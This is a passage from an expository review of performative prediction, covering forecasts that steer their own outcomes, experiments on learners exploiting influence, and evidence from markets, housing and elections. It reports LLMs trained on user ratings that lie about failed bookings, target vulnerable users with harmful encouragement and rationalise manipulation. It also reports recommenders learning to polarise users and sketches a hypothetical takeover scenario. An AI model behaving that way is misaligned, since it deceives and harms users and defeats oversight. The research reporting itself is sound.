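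Byrnes worried that a system might confuse causes with effects. Suppose it assigns a high probability to output X and a low probability to event Y, then learns that X would cause Y. It should raise its probability for Y, but it might instead lower its probability for X, and so avoid X because of what X would cause. He expected systems to get this right more often than not, but saw no way to guarantee that they always would.

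He also suggested that such a system might favour outputs with predictable consequences. Suppose a chatbot assigns a 70% probability to opening with a question and 30% to opening with an order. The question could get any of 500 equally likely replies, while the order would certainly get the reply "OK". Each exchange that begins with the question then has a probability of 0.14%, and the one that begins with the order has a probability of 30%. A program that looks for the most likely exchange will choose the order, even though the question is the more likely opening. If the program instead draws each opening at random according to its probability, it will ask the question 70% of the time.

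This distortion requires influence over the person who replies, but not feedback. There is some limited selection, because the search chooses an opening partly for how predictable the reply will be. That selection comes from the program that turns probabilities into text, so the system could steer conversations even if the network's probabilities were completely undistorted.

### Answers that never occurred in training

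A good record couldn't distinguish the plain weather model from the scheming one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) describes a similar problem in an oracle trained on historical data. A model that exploits its influence may behave differently only after deployment, when people act on what it publishes.

Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training would by default produce a system that considers each forecast separately, without trying to make later ones easier. They think it unlikely that the default would be a system that takes no account of any effect of its forecasts, and they know of no way to make such a system more likely. Even a system that doesn't recognise itself might accurately model a copy of itself and end up at a fixed point. They consider this less worrying than a deliberate choice among fixed points, although nobody would know in advance which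 one the system would reach.

A sufficiently capable model might also work out that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it never saw one in training. In an extreme scenario, people ask a superintelligent model to continue a text. The model considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over, studied the model's parameters, and filled the solar system with copies of this text, each followed by words that would turn the model hostile too. If that were true, almost every copy would continue with those words, so the model outputs them. Reading its own output makes it hostile, and it then carries out the takeover it had considered.

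Like the other fixed points, this one needs influence but no feedback, and the model has no hostile goal until after it has answered. But the model must take a bizarre hypothesis seriously and let the number of imagined copies outweigh their improbability. One critic found the scenario far-fetched and thought AI systems that openly pursue goals were a more convincing danger.

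## Experiments on whether learning algorithms exploit their influence

Demski argued that ordinary training would not favour a predictor that gives up accuracy now to make later questions easier, though training that copies or discards whole models might. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports experiments relevant to both claims. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's data that the system's own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction model trained in summer and then used on snowy roads faces a shift it did not cause. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does change its own data, but this is not a problem because the change is a reduction in crashes.

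Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model could get a perfect score by memorising the answers to its final test, but engineers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

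Changing the training method may reveal an incentive even if the scoring formula stays the same, so engineers can reveal one by accident. This is hard to detect, since a learner may fail to exploit an incentive either because the incentive is hidden or because the learner is too weak. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed problems so simple that they could expect a learner to exploit any incentive that was revealed. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program.

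### A wrong forecast that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers, A and B, each round and is penalized by the squared error. Both numbers are zero on average, so zero is the best forecast for each. B always has a variance of 1. A also varies, unless the learner's forecast for B in the previous round was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero.

Suppose A's variance is otherwise 1. A learner that always forecasts zero has an expected penalty of 2 per round, 1 for each number. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for B has an expected penalty of about 1.25 for B and none for A. The wrong forecast for B adds about 0.25 to the penalty in the current round and removes 1 from the penalty in the next.

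Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, almost never learning to make the wrong forecast. Like the recommender's nightly retraining, it treats each outcome as fixed, so the benefit that a wrong forecast would bring in the next round does not affect its updates.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a standard method for tuning settings such as the size of each adjustment. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies every learner's settings. With large populations and short intervals, learners often ended up forecasting more than 0.5 for B. Each learner still used gradient descent on the same penalty, but the program now selected which learners to keep based on penalties that their earlier forecasts had already affected.

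### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second test, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect each round, and its reward also depends on its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers made the agents *myopic*, meaning they learned only from the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

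Agents trained by a policy gradient alone learned to defect. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many agents learned to cooperate, even when the program compared them after every round and never added up rewards over time. The researchers explain that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too. Steady cooperators score 0 each round and steady defectors score −0.5, so a single round's scores already reflect earlier behaviour. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting scores 0.5, but only in the first round after the switch.

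Two further experiments separated the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of this correlation. In the first, an outer program adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over one or more rounds. The agents cooperated only if the total covered more than one round.

The second used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. It had no outer program and gave no weight to future rewards. But when an agent mostly repeats its last action, its average for each action comes mainly from rounds that followed the same action, so cooperation can look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent kept cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds.

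The Q-learning result is fragile, because every agent learned to defect unless the researchers started it in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a defection that turned out badly. The result still shows that a learner can act as if it were investing in the future when no part of it looks ahead.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to remove the incentive. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so a learner that makes a wrong forecast for B leaves the easy round to a rival. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so helping a rival lowers a learner's own standing. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without population-based training, and no Q-learning agent settled on cooperation. The exception was a population of 10 compared after every round, where agents still cooperated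 up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click and puts that article at the top. Readers become more interested in any topic they see there, and the more a type of reader likes the top article, the more often that type returns. The researchers trained 20 networks at a time, each with its own copy of the readership. In half the runs, they replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

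With this selection, the networks became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up almost the whole readership.

Krueger and colleagues built some of this drift into the simulation, so they compared networks of equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, there was less drift with selection than with ordinary training, and above 60% there was more. They infer that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive.

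Context swapping did not help here. The copies of the readership develop different tastes, so when a network moves between them, what worked in one copy may not work in the next.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation with a different remedy. When choosing which networks to copy, their program scored each one as if readers' interests had not changed, or had changed only as they would have without that network's influence. Interests then drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They also found that context swapping reduced drift at first, by slowing learning, but later increased both the networks' accuracy and the drift.

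Some drift remained under every method, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused a little. In this simulation, people become more interested in a topic the more often they see it, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topic. A system can therefore still change people's interests after engineers remove the reward for doing so. The original drift is also hard to interpret, because some of it came from accuracy alone.

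### Recommenders trained for long-term engagement

Many newer recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period. This objective openly gives them an incentive to change users, but experiments still need to test whether a standard algorithm will find a way to do it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

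The Q-learning recommender developed a strategy with three stages. For users on the left, it spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. It then showed left-wing articles for most of the second half. It used the same strategy for users on the right, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the articles that user liked.

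Showing a strong left user seven or eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones would lose about two clicks. If seeing the right-wing articles raised the user's click rate to 75%, the last 15 articles would bring about 11 clicks instead of 6, which would more than make up for the loss.

The recommender treated several new kinds of user the same way, so it had not simply memorised the five it trained on. A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the manipulative strategy when others were about as good. But the crude program also polarises some users by chance, so its rewards do not show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

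Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* its influence if, in some situation, it chooses differently from how it would have learned to choose in a world where recommendations did not change people. Researchers can run that comparison in a simulation but not on a real platform. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a related criterion, counting influence as goal-directed if the system would adapt its behaviour when people began to react differently to its content.

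By that criterion, one proposed safeguard may fail. Under it, the recommender maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so real changes of opinion do not raise its score. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people had reacted differently to what they saw, the model would predict different clicks, and the recommender would choose different content.

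In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a case closer to forecasting, in which the recommender gains by making users more predictable. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle. All users start near 130°, but users with tastes near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can please them more reliably. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, a second maximised engagement over time, and a third did the same with a penalty for changing users' tastes.

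| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the immediate one, but with items that users would originally have valued at about zero. The immediate recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The penalty made the long-term recommender much better on both other measures, but reduced its engagement by about 30%.

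Because a company cannot directly observe its users' true tastes, Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of how tastes change, using only records of what earlier recommenders had displayed and what users chose. A penalised recommender trained on this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation and that some real platforms may not.

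### Language models trained on users' ratings

Companies also train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what behavior this rewards by having one language model play the users and another learn from their ratings. The learner was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The researchers collected rated conversations, trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

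Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles:

- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted approval for it.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their ticket was booked, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

The smoking case is the closest to a predictor steering the outcome it forecasts. The simulated users who took up smoking enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the model's advice raised its ratings by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but they suggest that a model could learn to identify the few real users who would react this way.

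They tested that kind of targeting in the therapy conversations. Most of the simulated users now rated replies sensibly, while a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harm in its conversations with them and behaved well with everyone else. The model could read a short description of each user, but this happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original.

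The researchers tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. First, they added safety examples to the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used another language model to discard harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then talked more users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers found similar harm in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

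When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often described manipulating users for the users' own benefit. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. The training clearly favoured replies for their effects on ratings, but it is still unknown whether the model predicts those effects before it replies or has just learned which replies suit which users.

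All of these users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations lead to more manipulation.

Work with real users' reactions has found milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to write replies likely to receive a "Love Reaction". Messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received one, and the chatbot began to overuse them. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies before this training, 2.0% after a moderate version and 2.8% after an aggressive version, which sometimes led the chatbot to repeat the word over and over.

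*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. They also tend to skip the rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, and rate the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs up therefore favours flattery and long answers. The developers decided not to use such predictions as a direct reward, and now use them only to help rank candidate replies.

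These are mostly mistakes about cause and effect, like the Q-learning agent's, which attributed a reward to cooperation when its previous choice had caused it. Similarly, a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings can attribute a user's goodwill to a goodbye when the rest of the conversation caused it. The chatbot then says goodbye too often, but has not necessarily changed what anyone wants.

### Forecasts by language models

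There seems to be no published experiment, from 2026 or earlier, in which a language model continues training on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on performative prediction as mostly a search for models that do well on the data they produce, and a model that steers people could meet that standard.

Researchers train language models to forecast real events. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model generates several lines of reasoning, and the researchers rank them by how close the resulting forecasts came to the actual outcome. They then train the model on the ranking. All the forecasts for an event are compared with the same outcome, so a forecast cannot rank higher by changing that outcome.

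Researchers could run a basic test of steering without much difficulty by training the same language model on two simulated versions of the biased coin described earlier, one that responds to forecasts and one that doesn't. A final forecast near 70% for the responsive coin, instead of the honest 63.3%, would be a sign of steering. The other coin would provide the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires.

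That test would also cover a case missing from Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. In those tests, the benefit of influence always comes a round later, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast scores well at once. Passing them therefore doesn't show that a training method is safe for forecasting bank runs.

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists three ways a model could come to steer the outcome even if its training never calculates a forecast's effect on that outcome: training by a method other than gradient descent, a search for the best-scoring forecast, or a change in behaviour once the model has learned that it has influence.

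The unit tests address the first of these. They can show that a particular step, such as copying the best performers, rewards influence, and the same step would also reward influence in a much larger model. The firm that compared ten market models took a similar step by hand. How strongly this favours steering in practice depends on how much the versions differ and how noisy the results are, which small simulations cannot determine.

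The other two possibilities depend on what a model has learned. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the networks on the simulated news site had one layer of 100 units. Neither could represent what a forecast is or how people react to one, whereas a large language model's training text covers both. If gradient descent passes a unit test, it did not teach the small learner to exploit its influence, but a large model could still have learned the ability, or even the inclination, from its training text.

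## Field evidence from markets and elections

In a simulation, researchers set how strongly people react to a forecast, but in real markets and elections they have to measure it. This is difficult because a forecast usually reflects news that people would have reacted to anyway. If a newspaper warns that a bank is weak and depositors withdraw their money, they may be responding to the warning or to the bad accounts behind it. To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers need cases where the forecast changed but the news did not.

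Biggs reviews studies of runs on American banks before the federal government insured deposits. In the 1920s some states had their own deposit insurance, which roughly halved the number of banks that stopped paying out because of a run. But runs accounted for only a small share of all stoppages, and many of these banks later reopened. Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already weaker than the ones that survived. A run can make a sound bank fail, as Merton described, but this was probably not the usual reason banks failed.

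Researchers can rule out the influence of news by publishing a number they know to be false. In an online experiment that Biggs describes, visitors could see how often other people had downloaded each song, and the researchers later secretly reversed these figures. The least popular songs then gained downloads and the most popular lost them. The very best songs gradually recovered, so the false figures did not completely override what people liked.

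### The option formula

The best-known case from finance involves a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. A *call option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the *strike price*) on or before a given date. The formula uses the share's current price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's *volatility* (how much its price fluctuates) to calculate what the option should cost. It therefore predicts the prices at which options will trade, and traders can see those predictions.

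Suppose a share costs $100 and an option gives the right to buy it for $100 in three months. Ignoring interest, the formula values the option at about $4 if the share's volatility is 20% a year and about $6 if it is 30%. Traders can also use the formula to calculate volatility from an option's price. If this option sells for $6, its *implied volatility* is about 30%. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Economists' main test of the formula was to check whether they did.

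The formula did badly at first. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, option prices were 30% to 40% above its predictions on April 26, 1973, the day the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. Mathew Gladstein, a trader, had arranged to get theoretical prices from Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who had refined the formula and whose father wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Gladstein phoned Scholes and said the model was a joke. Scholes checked it and persuaded him that the market was wrong, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options. Such sales push prices down towards the formula's predictions.

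MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that by the late 1970s, the remaining differences in implied volatility between options on the same share were too small to matter economically. Fischer Black had been selling traders sheets of theoretical prices from the Black-Scholes formula, with instructions for finding two options on the same share that had different implied volatilities. If one was at 30% and the other at 25%, a subscriber would sell the first and buy the second. These trades would lower the first price and raise the second, bringing the implied volatilities closer together. Traders who followed the instructions were therefore helping the formula pass its main test, which was whether options on the same share had the same implied volatility.

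The formula also affected the conditions it assumed. It assumes that traders can borrow freely, which American rules did not allow. Regulators later let professional options traders borrow the full cost of the shares they held to offset their risks, as long as the holdings stayed close to the amounts the formula gave. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and because traders used it to exploit price differences, not simply because it had discovered an existing pattern.

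Mixon (2009) gives more of the credit to the exchange in *Option markets and implied volatility*. He studied brokers' quotes for options on about a dozen American shares between 1873 and 1875, a century before the formula. Implied volatilities already varied with the strike price, much as they do today, but options were far more expensive. He estimates that a one-month option on a share with a volatility of 30% had an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s, compared with 36% on a modern exchange. The drop appeared as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, before the formula had much time to spread.

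The exchange opened and the formula appeared at almost the same time, and MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can fully separate the effects of the two events. The general fall in prices is therefore weak evidence that the formula influenced the market. The similarity of implied volatilities across strike prices is better evidence, because Black's subscribers were trading on differences between them. Mixon's data also show that such differences existed long before anyone had the formula.

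The formula could have moved option prices without being able to push them to an arbitrary level. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that an options exchange, unlike Halley's comet, exists only because people keep it going, so their ideas trivially affect it. He contrasts this with what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have worked if sufficiently authoritative people had proposed it. A formula that valued options at a tenth of their usual price would have ruined the traders who sold at that price.

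### How the formula stopped working

The formula stopped fitting option prices closely after the stock market crash of October 1987. In *Implied Binomial Trees*, Rubinstein (1994) measured the fit using pairs of options that differed only in their strike prices. For each pair, he found the volatility at which the formula came closest to both prices and recorded the remaining percentage error. The error was about 2% for options on individual shares in 1976–78. The table gives his results for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index.

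| Year | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

MacKenzie and Bamford argue that use of the formula may have contributed to the crash. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a trading strategy derived from the formula and meant to limit their losses. It required them to sell more shares as prices fell. Suppose a fund wants protection for the next year against a share falling below $90, and the share's volatility is 20%. Ignoring interest, a fund following the formula would have sold about 27% of its holding at a price of $100, 46% at $90, and 69% at $80. If many funds follow this rule, each fall in price leads to sales that cause a further fall.

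On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, and S&P 500 futures, which the portfolio insurers mainly used, fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumptions about how prices move, the fall in futures had a probability of about 1 in 10^160. That night, banks refused credit to trading firms they feared would fail, which made those firms more likely to fail. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) likens this to Merton's bank run, but with the whole financial system at risk.

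Economists still don't know how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. To the extent that it did, the formula was self-defeating, because people who relied on it to protect their investments unintentionally made its assumptions less true. Afterwards, traders charged much more for options that would pay out in another crash, and implied volatilities have varied with strike price ever since.

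MacKenzie and Bamford describe a similar failure before the banking crisis of 2007–08, this time because people exploited the models for profit. Credit-rating agencies had released the models they used to rate bundles of loans, so banks could try different bundles until they found the riskiest that would still get a high rating. Securities backed by high-risk mortgages later defaulted at around a hundred times the rate that one agency, Standard & Poor's, had assumed in 2006. The assumption had been defensible on past evidence, but it encouraged banks to create securities for which it was false. The defaults were a side effect of the banks' pursuit of fees.

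In another of their cases, people did choose a model to change the outcome. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees all options traded on American exchanges, and would be in danger if an extreme price movement bankrupted many traders at once. In 1999 and 2000, MacKenzie found that the corporation was using models in which such movements are fairly common. MacKenzie and Bamford say it adopted these models to make extreme movements less likely.

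### House-price estimates

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of the market value of 104 million homes, called Zestimates, which both buyers and sellers can see. An attractive street raises both a home's Zestimate and its price, so a correlation between the two does not show that the estimate affects the price.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used updates to Zillow's algorithm to get around this. They recorded Zillow's estimates for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh every two weeks for two years. Zillow updated its algorithm three times in 2019, and each update suddenly changed the estimates for most homes, although the homes themselves had not changed. If prices followed, the estimates were probably the reason. The method assumes that people's own valuations of features such as an extra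 bedroom did not change in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm's.

A 1% higher estimate before a home went on sale raised its asking price by 0.73%. The effect was 0.58% when the researchers used only homes listed within about a month of an update. After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.08% for a given asking price. If the estimate for a $400,000 home was 5% too high, the seller would ask for about $14,700 too much, and buyers who saw that estimate would pay about $1,600 more at the same asking price.

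Zillow then uses asking prices and sale prices to update its estimates, both for the home itself and for similar homes nearby. The estimates influence these prices, so they also influence later estimates. In 2022 Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Part of that difference may arise because the algorithm can use an asking price that its earlier estimate helped to set.

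Fu and colleagues find that errors fade under this kind of feedback, although it could in principle make them spread and persist. They fade because each step passes on only part of the error and because the algorithm averages over many homes. Even if every other step passed on the error in full, an effect of 0.73 per round would shrink an initial error of 10% to less than 0.5% after ten rounds. In the theorems, retraining settled down under the same condition, that each round passes on less than the whole error.

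The researchers checked the prediction against the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which temporarily pushed prices up in some neighbourhoods and down in others. If feedback kept such disturbances going, the gap between the two groups should have lasted or widened, but it shrank and disappeared within a few months. This suggests that feedback does not sustain accidental errors in these cities, but it is weaker evidence about an error that the algorithm keeps making for the same kind of home.

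Other studies also find that the estimates affect prices. In 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, Yu (2020) found that prices responded to changes in the estimate that had nothing to do with the home. Fu and colleagues report that Yu also found people relied on the estimate more when other information was harder to process. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* examines whether the effects differ between rich and poor neighbourhoods, since the estimates tend to be less accurate in poor ones. Miller reports in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* that the study nevertheless found that the estimates benefited the Pittsburgh market overall and reduced inequality.

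Zillow updated its algorithm to make it more accurate, and prices changed because people trusted its estimates. None of this suggests that Zillow chose those estimates to move prices.

### Warnings from a trusted investor

People can believe a forecast completely and still make it false. Suppose a famous investor buys a company's shares at $30 and her admirers rush to copy her, raising the price to $33. Their buying makes her forecast appear right at once, but perhaps only for a few months, because the price will drop again if the company's earnings disappoint.

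A warning from the same investor could have the opposite effect. Suppose she says that private equity funds, which buy companies not traded on a stock exchange, will earn poor returns, and investors withdraw so much money that the funds can afford only five projects instead of ten. Ten projects returning 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2% would have averaged 11%. The best five would average 16%, so her prediction of low returns would raise the funds' returns.

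This argument assumes that the funds can tell good projects from bad ones and that nobody replaces the money that left. It is also hard to test, because private equity returns depend on risks that outsiders cannot easily measure. If this happened repeatedly, investors would learn to buy after her warnings, which would weaken the effect. Until then, she would lose her reputation over warnings that would have been correct if nobody had listened. So a forecaster who cares about her reputation may have a reason to publish something other than what she believes.

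A simpler kind of self-defeating forecast has better evidence. Biggs describes how economists found that shares in small companies had earned higher returns than shares in large ones. Investors who believed the finding bought small companies' shares, and in later studies the difference had disappeared. Only a minority of investors had to act to remove it, whereas a bank run needs many depositors.

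### Polls, forecasts and turnout

Simon's bandwagon and underdog effects concern which candidate people choose, but a poll can also affect whether they vote. If the favourite's supporters stay at home because they think she is certain to win, her lead shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind.

A change in French election law made it possible to measure how exit polls affect both turnout and vote choice. Some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had revealed the result in mainland France, until the reform moved their voting earlier. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the exit polls had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. The people who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. These effects are large, but polls taken weeks before an election may have smaller ones because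 they leave far more doubt about the result.

Ordinary polls may have much less influence. Polls of the same election often disagree, and Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues used this in an experiment reported in *One in a Million* (2020). Before the 2010 elections for US governors, they randomly showed some voters a poll with a close race and others a poll without one. This changed voters' beliefs about how close the race was but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout.

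Evidence from Switzerland suggests the opposite. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2017) uses daily counts of postal votes in Geneva to compare turnout just before and just after the release of polls on national referendums. Turnout rose sharply after a close poll, and close polls had the largest effects where newspapers covered them most. One possible reason for the difference is that friends, newspapers and campaigns can all discuss a published poll, while a private message from a researcher reaches only one voter. But the American experiments assigned polls at random, whereas the Swiss result depends on the assumption that nothing else important happened when the polls were released.

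The way a forecaster presents a result also matters. If a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%. The two figures describe the same forecast, but the second sounds much more decisive. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw her expected vote share, and that many confused the two figures.

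In a second experiment, participants played a game where they had to pay to vote. They voted less often when the forecast gave one side a high chance of winning, while forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect. The game separates the forecast from real political news, but people may weigh a small payment differently from a trip to a polling station. Westwood and colleagues also found that Americans who expected a decisive result were less likely to say they had voted. This evidence is weaker because people who expect a decisive result may differ from other voters in many ways.

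All these studies show that forecasts can influence elections, at least under some conditions. They do not show that any pollster or forecaster chose a figure because of its influence.

### Attempts to move a prediction market

The price in a prediction market is a public forecast that anybody with enough money can change. Somebody who wants a candidate to look strong can raise the price by buying contracts that pay out if she wins, just as the trader with a stake in a bank's failure could push up the forecast of a run. This works only if other traders do not quickly push the price back.

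Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) describes an experiment in a real-money market on the 2000 American presidential election. They placed large bets at random times, so their trades did not reflect any news. Prices moved at first but soon returned to about their previous level.

Rasooly and Rozzi got a less reassuring result in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They randomly moved the prices in 817 markets and then recorded them every hour. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities. The experiment shows that a false forecast can last for weeks in a quiet market, but it doesn't show that the forecast changes anyone's opinion about the event.

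Outside experiments, a trader's motive is hard to establish. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied betting on the exchange Intrade during the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign. A single trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost roughly $4 million. The trader may have been trying to encourage Romney's donors and supporters by making the race look closer, or may have expected Romney to win.

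A plan of that kind works only if the price stays wrong long enough for people to notice it, and they then change how they vote or whether they vote at all. The random trades tested only the first condition. The closest evidence on the second comes from the polling studies. In the American field experiments, even voters who believed the poll results they were given were no more or less likely to vote.

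## Field evidence from forecasts about individual users and patients

An election poll is one forecast that thousands of people read, while a video platform makes a separate forecast for each user and video, which the user normally never sees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a similar contrast between economics, where a central forecast about the whole economy changes events, and machine learning, where each prediction changes the behaviour of the person it concerns.

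*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, chooses which videos to show. When a user opens the app, software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each one, it predicts how long she would watch and whether she would like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score, using weights that reflect the company's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

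The predictions therefore decide which videos she has a chance to watch. Suppose the software predicts that she would watch a cookery video for 20 seconds and a train video for 5, and displays only the cookery video. If she watches it for 20 seconds, that forecast was right. The forecast for the train video may be badly wrong, but the company won't find out, because she never had the chance to watch it. Hardt's model of retraining, in which predictions settle on a video's quality, includes a watch time for every video in every round, whereas a real platform has watch times only for the videos it displays.

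### Measuring influence by rearranging search results

How much a company can influence its users depends on what it could display as well as on what it displays now. In 2022 Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this called *performative power*. Researchers choose an outcome, such as whether somebody clicks a certain link, and a set A of other algorithms that the company could use. If a₀ is the current algorithm and z(q, a) is the outcome in case q under algorithm a, then

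performative power = the maximum, over all a in A, of the average over cases q of |z(q, a₀) − z(q, a)|

A predictor's performative power is the largest average change in the outcome that any alternative to its current outputs would cause. A weather service has no performative power over rain, because changing the forecast doesn't change the rain. Researchers who test only a few alternatives get a lower limit on performative power, because one they left out might have a larger effect.

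In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how changes to a search page affect what people click. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide the advertisements or shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and test users did not seem to notice. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

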